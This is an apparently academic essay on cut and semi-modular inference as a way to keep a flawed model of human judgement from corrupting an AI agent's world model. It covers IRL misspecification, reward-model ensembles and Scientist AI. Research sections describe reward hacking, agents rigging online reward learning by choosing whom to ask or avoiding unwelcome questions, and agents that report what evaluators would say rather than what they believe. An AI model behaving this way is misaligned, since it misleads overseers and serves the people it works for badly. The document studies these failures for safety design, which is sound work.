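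Jacob and colleagues also mention raising each module's likelihood to its own power without a second stage. This reduces feedback, but it also reduces the information the suspect data provide about θ₂, a problem that the auxiliary copy solves.

Frazier and Nott also suggest using alternative losses to diagnose the model. If the cut and full posteriors disagree under the original likelihood but agree under a loss that ignores outliers, outliers are a likely cause of the conflict. The analyst can then model the outliers directly and may no longer need the cut.

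A single influence parameter can be too crude when several modules are suspect. Suppose a third instrument also gives 10,000 readings, with a mean of 0.1, and its bias has the same prior. The estimate of θ₁ is 0.49 ± 0.07 with η = 1 for both suspect instruments and 0.00 ± 0.20 with η = 0 for both. If each instrument has its own η, the analyst can cut the second and keep the third, which gives 0.08 ± 0.09. The first step of semi-modular inference then raises each suspect likelihood to its own power, and the second step redraws the downstream parameters as before.

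Choosing a value of η for each module is difficult. A grid of ten values for each of five modules has 100,000 combinations, and each one requires a separate semi-modular analysis. With so many combinations, one may also get the best predictive score by chance. An analyst can reduce the search by fixing η at 1 for modules that have passed independent checks and at 0 for those with known faults, then tuning only the rest.

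## How models of human judgement go wrong, and how the error shows

An agent meant to do what people want has to learn what that is from their choices, ratings or demonstrations. To interpret this evidence, it needs a model of human judgement, which specifies how people's behaviour depends on the facts and on what they value. This model is usually the speculative module, like the regression in the HPV example.

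Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard formal version of the problem. It represents what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation. It represents the person's behaviour by a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. IRL infers the reward function from the policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function.

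### The exponential choice model

Most work on IRL assumes that people pick better options with exponentially higher probability:

P(option a) ∝ exp(β × value of a),

where the value of an option includes the later rewards it leads to. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. If one of two options is better by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. Researchers call such a person noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational.

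With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which language model developers use to train reward models, networks that score responses to a prompt. Developers fit the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one human raters preferred, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

The choice model serves as a likelihood, so a prior over reward functions and some observed choices give a posterior. If people do not choose as the model assumes, the posterior can still concentrate on some reward function, as in any misspecified model. An analyst can check an instrument against a reference standard, but cannot check an inferred reward function this way, because nobody can observe a person's reward function directly.

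Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, describe several ways to infer the wrong values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. An algorithm that overestimates a person's abilities may infer that they strongly prefer not to do things they actually can't do. Values are even harder to infer from long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions, and a model that includes the real goal predicts fewer if it gets just two days wrong. Accurate predictions of behaviour are therefore weak evidence that the inferred values are right.

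Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), measured how much a wrong choice model harms inference. They simulated people with various known biases and compared inference that used the correct bias with inference that always assumed exponential choice with β = 10. The wrong model did far more harm than the biases, some of which improved inference when the algorithm accounted for them. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't see a better one further away. The exponential model can explain that route only if the nearby reward is almost as good.

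### Goals and biases that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm cannot learn both people's biases and their goals from behaviour alone. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner contains all of a person's biases. Even if the algorithm knows the person's policy perfectly, any reward function fits that policy, because it can be paired with a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward. An agent that relies on behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

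Statisticians often settle such ties by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the largest immediate reward;
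- the person wants to avoid everything they do, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program.

The same argument applies to a reasonable explanation and its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. In the exponential model, exp(β × value) stays the same if β and every value change sign. Someone who pursues a goal with occasional mistakes acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and nearly always gets it wrong. The usual requirement that β be positive excludes the second explanation, but no observation supports that requirement.

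These results depend on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias and because judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The result about opposite goals does not need this conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these normative assumptions have to come from outside the data. People often agree about each other's goals, so they presumably share such assumptions.

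### How much a small error matters

Designers must therefore assume some choice model and hope it is close enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how the error in the inferred reward depends on the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model.

Their worst-case result is that even a very small error in the assumed model of a person's behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. When actions are continuous, then for any assumed model, any data set and any divergence above zero, the person could behave in a way that stays within that divergence of the model in every situation, yet makes the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceed half its largest possible value.

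In an example from the paper, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a person with a higher θ prefers higher actions. The person behaves as assumed unless θ is below 0.001. Below that, a tiny interval around the observed action is a billion times more likely than the model assumes. Suppose that interval lies near 0.9 and has probability 10⁻¹² under the assumed model. The divergence is then only 0.02, but inference under the assumed model gives a θ near 1 when the true value is near 0. A person with θ below 0.001 would choose from the interval only about once in a thousand times. Hong and colleagues consider cases like this too contrived to worry about in practice.

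Their average-case result is more encouraging:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets. The result requires the log probability of every action to curve downwards, by at least c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again later. They give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

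They tested the relationship on small grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated people were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the game. In all these tests, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash short of the landing pad. As they mixed more of this policy into the assumed model, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. These tests are a mild challenge because the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room to mistake a bias for a goal.

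Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance between parameters to measure error, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when one is the negative of the other.

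They also give an exact condition for tolerable error. The exponential model recovers the reward to within a given distance only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some reward function within that distance of the true one. A wrong β meets this condition. If the person's β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, the inferred rewards are all twice as large as the true ones, but their order is right. The same two researchers had proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

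Many other small errors fail the test. Suppose a person prefers one option by only 0.02. With β = 1, they choose it 50.5% of the time. If the algorithm estimates that figure one percentage point too low, it infers the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error. Skalse and Abate prove that every choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this weakness.

A slightly wrong discount factor, the rate at which a person values later rewards relative to immediate ones, can also be enough. Suppose the reward function gives 990 for entering a room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A person with a discount factor of 0.99 values the later loss at 990, so the two cancel and the room does not affect their behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.991, each visit has a net value of −1. Larger bonuses and penalties leave a larger remainder, so any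 error in the discount factor, however small, leads to a distance of at least 0.5 for some reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about the effects of the person's actions.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, which rules out ever larger bonuses, and derive a bound on the divergence that is proportional to the error in the discount factor. But the bound can be too loose to offer any protection. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.991, it allows a divergence of 111. Skalse and Abate's distance does not account for how strongly the person feels, so reversing a preference of 0.02 counts as a complete failure, even though the person would hardly mind. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their negative results, as long as the true one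 is kept. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since studied misspecification together with the problem of non-unique rewards.

### Recognising input that no goal explains

A robot may at least be able to notice when its model is failing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from the observation that if a person's input looks unlikely under every goal the robot can represent, the real goal is probably not among them. Their robot therefore infers β along with the goal θ:

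posterior(θ, β) ∝ prior(θ, β) × exp(−β × cost of the input under θ) / Z(θ, β),

where Z adds up the same exponential over all the inputs the person could have given. A high β for some goal means that this goal explains the input well. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every goal, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input. All goals need a common scale, because doubling every cost and halving β changes nothing.

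Suppose a robot considers only two goals for carrying a cup: staying near the table (A) and staying away from a laptop (B). It can take three routes, with penalties of 0, 2 and 1 under A, and 2, 0 and 2 under B. One person demonstrates route 1, the best route under A, five times. Another demonstrates route 3 five times to keep the cup away from their body, a goal the robot cannot represent. The table gives the resulting probability of A, starting from even odds.

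| Method | Route 1 five times | Route 3 five times |
|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 3 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Power posterior, β = 3 and α = 1 | 99.3% | 92% |
| β inferred from 0, 1 and 3 | 99.5% | 55% |

With β fixed, the robot becomes certain of A in both cases, because route 3 is less bad under A than under B. If the robot infers β as well, it can tell the two cases apart. After five demonstrations of route 3, it assigns a 90% probability to β = 0 and has learned almost nothing about the goal.

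Lowering β resembles lowering the power in a power posterior, since both flatten the likelihood and both return the prior at zero. But Z changes with β, so the probabilities of the possible inputs still add up to one and we can use Bayes' theorem to infer β from the data, which we cannot do for a power. Unlike the coarsening power, the inferred β depends on how well the goals explain the input. Changing β can also change which goal fits best, which changing a power cannot do.

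Bobu and colleagues illustrated the method with a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three goals: moving efficiently, staying near the table and avoiding a laptop. It inferred the right goal and the highest β from a perfect simulated demonstration of staying near the table. It inferred the same goal with a somewhat lower β from a real person's demonstration. When the simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, the posterior spread over all the goals at the lowest values of β.

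People can also correct a robot by pushing it as it moves. To estimate β quickly enough, the robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. A sideways push that lowers the cup a little is an inefficient way to lower it, so the robot estimates a low β. When a person pushed to keep the cup upright, a goal the robot could not represent, a robot with fixed β wrongly changed its preferred distance from the table and began to oscillate. A robot that estimated β mostly avoided this mistake, but it still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

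The method detects a wrong model only if the person's behaviour looks like noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong goal may explain an input fairly well, and that this becomes more likely as the robot can represent more goals. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a bias causes the same problem. Alice had nine days to do a tedious task that she cared about, and she put it off until the last day. Their algorithm assumed exponential choice and inferred both the reward and the amount of noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she did the task, the algorithm attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Her procrastination was systematic,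 so for most of the nine days it looked like a different goal rather than a bad fit.

Good fit also cannot expose the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since all of them fit perfectly.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models use a different warning sign, disagreement between reward models. A language model trained on a single reward model tends to produce responses that score well because of the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. Developers can instead train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores, so that an error made by only one of them has less effect. This resembles bagging, but the reward models usually differ in their random starting points instead of being trained on resampled data. The Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between scores, so developers have to give all the reward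 models a common zero point before combining their scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensembles help. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then trained each model on the same human preferences with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like the training data, but they often disagreed on new responses. When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, including about responses that the others rated much lower.

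The diversity of an ensemble therefore depends on how early in training its members start to differ. In one test, the largest reward models chose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that did not. The larger model was trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking.

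Some errors survived in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that language models picked up in training because all the reward models rewarded them:

- A chat assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
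- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Averaging the reward models' scores could not remove these errors, just as bagging cannot remove a bias that every resampled data set shares. The scores also looked reliable because the reward models agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes the language model toward responses unlike any in the human data, and that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on those responses.

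The raters showed no preference for lists and only a slight one for longer summaries, which training then greatly exaggerated, so the raters were not necessarily at fault. If raters do make a systematic error, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones, every ensemble member learns it from the same ratings, and there is no reason to expect members to disagree just because their pretraining differed. Testing for that error would require a judge who does not share it.

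Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model merged from several specialised networks, describes designs that put several small output layers on one shared network, train small add-on modules for each member, or average the members' parameters into a single model. It reports that add-on modules protected better against reward hacking than separate output layers did. Most of these designs save computation by having the members share a pretrained network, but in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, members that shared their pretraining also shared more of their errors.

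## Separating an agent's world model from its model of human judgement

An agent that learns about the world and about people's wishes in one joint model uses what people say to revise its beliefs about the world. If its model of human judgement is wrong, it revises those beliefs wrongly. A cut would keep this error out of its beliefs about the world, because the agent would learn them from observations alone and then use them to interpret what people say.

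No published agent seems to learn this way. So far, researchers have used cut inference for statistical analyses like the study of papillomavirus and cancer. The case for the design therefore rests on arithmetic, theorems about cut posteriors, and proposals that separate the parts of an agent by other means.

### The design as two modules

The world model is the part of the agent's model that represents facts and predicts what will happen. Write F for the facts and X for the observations that bear on them. In the model of human judgement, people's ratings, choices or statements H depend on F, on their values V and on a bias b. The world model goes upstream and the model of human judgement downstream, so the cut posterior is

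p(F | X) × p(V, b | F, H).

Suppose an agent runs the heating in an office. F is the room temperature and V is the temperature the occupants find most comfortable, both in degrees above 20°C. The true value of both is 0. The agent has 25 thermometer readings with mean 0, 10,000 guesses from occupants about how warm the room is, and 10,000 answers about how warm they would like it. The guesses and the answers both average 1, because occupants overstate temperatures by a degree. Every reading, guess and answer has noise of variance 1. The priors for F and V are flat, and each kind of question has its own bias with prior N(0, 0.1²). The numbers for the room temperature are the same as in the two-instrument example, with the occupants as the suspect instrument.

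| Method | Room temperature F (truth 0) | Preferred temperature V (truth 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Bagged posterior, M = N | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
| Occupants' data coarsened, α = 50 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.17 |
| Cut posterior | 0.00 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |

Bagging barely changes the full posterior, because every resampled set of guesses still averages about 1. Coarsening makes the 10,000 guesses count as about 50, which moves the room temperature estimate part of the way back. With α = 1, that estimate would be 0.04 ± 0.20, almost the same as under the cut, and the preferred temperature estimate would be 1.00 ± 1.00, wide enough to include the true value.

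The cut corrects the estimate of the room temperature but does not change the estimate of the preferred temperature, V. Only the occupants' answers provide information about V, so there is no feedback to remove, and the estimate of V stays ten standard deviations from the truth.

An agent that estimates the fact correctly but the value wrongly can make a worse decision than one that gets both wrong. The agent changes the temperature by V − F, which should be zero. Under the full posterior it heats the room by only 0.2 degrees, because the two errors nearly cancel, while under the cut it heats the room by 1.0. If the occupants had understated what they wanted, with answers averaging −1, the errors would have added up, and the agent would have cooled the room by 1.8 degrees under the full posterior and 1.0 under the cut. A designer therefore cannot assume that protecting the agent's estimates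 of facts will improve its actions.

The cut guarantees that the distribution of F stays the same whatever people say. Even if the occupants guessed 30 degrees, the estimate would still be 0.00 ± 0.20. If the thermometer module is also correct and has enough data, the estimate converges on the true temperature. Both claims assume that human judgement doesn't affect the estimate in any other way. For example, an engineer who threw out the thermometers that disagreed with the occupants would restore the feedback that the cut removed.

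### Values have no upstream data

An upstream module needs its own data. An agent can learn a room's temperature from a thermometer, but its evidence about what people want is what they say and do, which it can only interpret through its model of human judgement. More of this evidence would not help, because the agent cannot distinguish people's goals from their biases by behaviour alone.

The best reply is that people's errors about facts can reveal their bias. Suppose the model gives the occupants a single bias that affects both their guesses of the temperature and their answers about comfort. The cut model estimates the room temperature at 0 and attributes the excess in the guesses to bias, which it estimates at 0.99 ± 0.20. Subtracting this bias from the answers about comfort gives a preferred temperature of 0.01 ± 0.20. The full posterior puts the bias at only 0.20, which gives a preferred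 temperature of 0.80 ± 0.09. The cut therefore improves the estimate of the preferred temperature, which no thermometer can measure. Designers could similarly estimate bias in a survey about values by including questions with known answers.

This correction depends on assuming a common bias. If the occupants misjudge temperatures but know exactly what they like, the preferred temperature is 1, and the corrected estimate is wrong by five standard deviations. Thermometer readings can't be used to distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to decide which errors about facts carry over to statements about wishes.

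Designers can also write some requirements down instead of learning them from ratings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. In the office, the specification might require the room to stay between 17 and 26 degrees. This requirement refers only to facts, so applying it requires no model of the occupants' judgement. Written specifications suit limits better than preferences, because a range of safe temperatures does not show which one people would enjoy.

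The verifier's guarantee, like that of a cut, is only as good as the world model. Under the proposal, that model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes them as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn them from experience, refining a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction that software can check. It cites work that measures the error of such abstractions, but presents the overall approach as a vision for future agents. A cut could keep ratings from influencing a learned world model of this kind, but it could not correct a wrong specification.

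### Facts that reach the agent through testimony

A strict cut sends everything people say to the downstream module. This loses little information in an office with thermometers, but an agent that answers questions about history or medicine has almost no measurements of its own, so its upstream module would return little more than the prior.

The most developed reply is Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system observes that someone made a statement and treats the statement's truth as a hidden cause. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for preparing training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code enter as facts, and nearly everything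 else as "source S asserted X", with details such as the author and date. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the research organisation developing the design, gives the example of a forecast that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data record who made the forecast and in what context, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true.

Whenever the data record that someone asserted X, training requires the predictor to consider "X is true" as part of the explanation. The predictor is therefore trained to assign probabilities to facts even in fields where its data contain only people's assertions. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be favoured over other explanations, because one fact can account compactly for what many sources say. They regard this assumption as still needing empirical testing. They also specify what the sorting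 of records must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

In this design, testimony still changes the estimates of facts, so it is not a cut. It resembles the full posterior with the wider bias prior, which nearly matched the cut for the two instruments. Like a full posterior, it can be overconfident if its assumptions about the biases are wrong. Suppose 100 sources report a quantity, and each has a bias with standard deviation 1. If the biases are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.1. If every pair of biases has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the sources read each other, the standard error is 0.71. In the second case, a predictor that assumed independence would give an interval about seven times too narrow. Bengio and colleagues accept that misspecification can make the posterior wrong.

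They offer weaker guarantees about values than about facts. A record that someone called torture wrong is true or false under any theory of ethics, so it can serve as data. The question of whether torture is wrong may not have a definite answer, and even if it does, they don't guarantee that the predictor will converge on it.

A designer could also divide testimony between the modules. Reports from sources with a good record on checkable questions could go upstream with the measurements, while a cut or a small influence parameter limits the effect of the rest. But a source's record on checkable questions may not carry over to the uncheckable ones, where the agent most needs it.

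### People as part of the world

People act on the world that the upstream module has to describe. If occupants open windows when they feel too warm, the thermometer readings depend on their preferences. Under Liu and Goudie's rule for building modules, we then follow the arrows backwards from a thermometer reading to the window, to the person who opened it, and to V. The upstream module therefore includes the preferences and the model of how people act on them, which the cut was meant to keep out.

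A sensor on the window would solve the problem for past data. If its records belong to the human group, the rule stops at those records, and the upstream module takes the state of the window as given without modelling why anyone opened it. But to forecast tomorrow's temperature, the agent has to predict whether someone will open the window.

To stay separate from the model of human judgement, the world model needs its own account of behaviour, such as how often people open windows at each temperature. Designers would judge this account by its predictions and never infer preferences from it. Steinhardt and Evans warned that a model can predict people well while getting their values wrong. Here that is an advantage, because the world model needs only good predictions. The drawback is that the account becomes less reliable when circumstances change. Past frequencies are little help in predicting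 what occupants will do once building work starts in the street, though a good model of what they want might help.

The agent's forecasts can also change what people do. Bengio and colleagues treat each published prediction as an intervention, so the predictor estimates what would happen if that prediction came out. Sometimes more than one prediction would come true if published. For example, a forecast that a lecture will be full may attract people, while a forecast that it will be empty may keep them away. The facts do not determine which forecast to publish, so the choice requires a value judgement, and even a perfect cut would not keep values out of the agent's factual output in such cases. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit.

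### Actions that choose the data

The agent's estimates of people's values guide its actions, and its actions determine what it observes. An agent convinced that people like warm rooms will collect most of its readings in warm rooms.

If the world model is correct, this slows learning but does not bias it. The probability of a reading, given where the agent took it, does not depend on why the agent took it there. The upstream module must treat the actions as given, because using them as evidence would let the ratings that prompted them influence the module.

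If the world model is wrong, its estimates can depend on which data the agent collects. Suppose the cost of heating rises with the square of the setting, but the world model assumes a straight line. If the agent tries settings spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has slope 1. If the model of human judgement leads it to try settings spread evenly between 1 and 2 instead, the slope is 3. The model of human judgement has then changed an upstream parameter, even though the upstream data contain no ratings. To prevent this, the designer could estimate upstream parameters only from readings taken on a fixed schedule, but the agent would then spend time on settings that nobody wants.

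An agent's actions can also affect what it learns about values. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings a reward of 1. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

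A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it learns, on average over the possible outcomes. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover it but not alter it. This holds if the parents always agree.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. The process is unriggable because each colour remains equally likely to be the rewarded one, but the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some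 uninfluenceable one. However, that equivalent process can reward something quite different from what the designer intended.

The test of the career example uses a grid of twelve squares, with money one step from the start in one direction and a stethoscope one step in the other. The mother is further away than the father, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The proposed remedy is a counterfactual learner, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case asking the mother. In the table, her answer counts as correct.

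| What the parents would say | Behaviour of the ordinary learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, although her answer is already certain | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner avoids asking because the answer would lower its expected reward. Until it asks, it remains formally undecided and can count half the value of the money.

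A cut does not prevent this manipulation. It stops ratings from changing the agent's beliefs about the facts, but the agent can still change the ratings by influencing the people who give them. Cutting can even make a learning process riggable. In the version of the office with a common bias, suppose the agent has the thermometer readings and the answers about comfort but has not yet asked anyone to guess the temperature. It estimates that people prefer a temperature of 1.00 ± 0.10, so the probability that they prefer less than 0.75 is 0.6%. If it now asks for 10,000 guesses and learns from them through a cut, that probability will rise to 20% on average over the guesses it expects.

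Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot have this effect, because an agent's expected posterior always equals its current belief. The cut breaks this rule because it attributes every difference between the guesses and the thermometers to the occupants, including the part caused by thermometer error. An agent that would gain more if people preferred cooler rooms would therefore have a reason to ask, and one that would gain more if they preferred warmer rooms would have a reason not to.

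Fixing the questions in advance removes that choice, much as the counterfactual learner does. Bengio and colleagues take a related precaution by training each version of their predictor on a fixed data set. The effects of a version's predictions can appear only as ordinary observations in a later, larger data set, so training never rewards a version for influencing its own data. Later versions, however, still learn from a world that earlier versions have affected.

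These precautions conflict with another aim of safe design, letting people correct the agent while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the people who modify it. For the process to be uninfluenceable, designers must decide in advance whom the agent should ask and what counts as asking.

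### Optimising against the value estimate

An agent that searches for the action with the highest estimated value tends to find actions whose value it has overestimated. Reward hacking is one case of this problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats the problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper gives the example, probably apocryphal, of a nail factory that made tiny useless nails to meet a quota for number and huge useless ones to meet a quota for weight.

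With a correct model, Bayesian estimates already allow for the tendency of top-rated options to be overrated. Suppose the true values of the options have standard deviation 1, and so do the errors in their ratings. The agent should then halve every rating. If it believes the errors have standard deviation 0.1, it reduces each rating by only 1%. When it picks the best of ten options, it expects a value of about 2.2 but gets 1.1 on average. With a million options, it expects 6.8 and gets 3.4.

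In this case, the real value of the selected option still rises as the search grows, so the agent is overconfident but not yet harmful. But if a few options have enormous errors, a large enough search will select an option because of its error, and its real value may be no better than average. The cut prevents ratings from creating such errors in the agent's factual beliefs, but it leaves the errors in the value estimates, so the search can still select options because of them.

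The best reply is caution under uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that standard training can commit to one explanation of the data when others fit equally well. Optimisation then finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Scientist AI would instead average over all plausible interpretations of an instruction and reject an action that is dangerous under some of them. For example, if an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under an interpretation with 10% probability, and no chance under the others, the overall chance is 2%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would therefore block the action, even though it is harmless under the most likely interpretation.

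This only works if the correct interpretation keeps a reasonable probability. In the office, 10,000 answers have made the posterior for the preferred temperature so narrow that the true value is ten standard deviations away, so averaging over it offers no protection. Coarsening the answers before averaging would help, because with α = 1 the true value is only one standard deviation away. The agent also has to think of the correct interpretation, and according to the 2025 proposal, no practical search can guarantee finding every good theory.

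Bengio and colleagues have since proved a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small, since serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk and training never rewards them. But the theorem measures danger using the probabilities of the ideal posterior that the predictor approximates. If a wrong model of human judgement makes that posterior assign a low probability of harm to a harmful action, the bound does not cover the resulting harm.

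### Blocking gradients and freezing networks

Many agents are neural networks without an explicit posterior to cut. Training adjusts a network's parameters along a gradient, the direction of change that affects the error most. An engineer can block the gradient partway through, so that errors in the later layers don't change the earlier ones, or can freeze the earlier layers once they are trained. For example, an engineer could train a network to predict observations, freeze its layers, and then train a smaller network on top of them using ratings.

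In this arrangement, as in a cut, ratings cannot alter the upstream parameters. But a frozen network normally supplies one estimate of the facts without its uncertainty, so the result is overconfident in the same way as a plug-in estimate. The method of Song and colleagues is closer to a true cut because it trains the downstream network on many draws from the upstream posterior. Their upstream quantities can be predictions as well as parameters, so the draws could be forecasts from several world models. However, world models that differed only in their random seeds would probably share errors, as reward models do.

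Freezing a layer's parameters does not control how later layers use its output. A network trained on human text may represent both the temperature of a room and what the occupants believe it to be. The layers trained on ratings can use either, and training will make them rely on whichever predicts the ratings better. The agent could then act on the occupants' beliefs even though its frozen layers contain an accurate estimate of the temperature.

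Ratings can also influence the upstream network without any gradient, for example if engineers train several world models and keep the one whose finished agent gets the highest ratings. Bengio and colleagues rule out a similar loophole by requiring that the choice between saved versions of the predictor depend only on the fixed data.

The 2025 plan for Scientist AI also has a one-way structure, but it separates theories from answers rather than facts from values. One network learns theories from observations. A second network, the inference machine, learns to answer questions and can be trained entirely on data simulated under those theories, in which case information would flow only from theories to answers. But in practice, the inference machine may also estimate how well each theory fits the observations. A theory whose consequences are hard to compute would then seem to fit worse than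 it does, so the inference machine's limitations would affect how the first network ranks theories.

### Whether ratings change beliefs or only reports

The value of protecting a world model depends on whether training on ratings changes what a network represents as true or only what it outputs.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. In one example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. Even if every label is right, the agent can fit the training data perfectly either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying what the engineer would conclude. These two policies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

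The main theorem concerns training that does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. Another theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a way the agent can learn, every agent that remains optimal under all changes in its environment is a simulator. The occupants' one-degree error is easy to learn, so an agent rewarded for agreeing with them would report 21 degrees even though its own model's estimate was 20.

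In this theory, ratings corrupt the reports and leave the beliefs intact. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that the agent is optimal under every change, because earlier results show that such an agent must have learned how its environment really works. A less capable network might fit the ratings by changing its beliefs, its reports or both.

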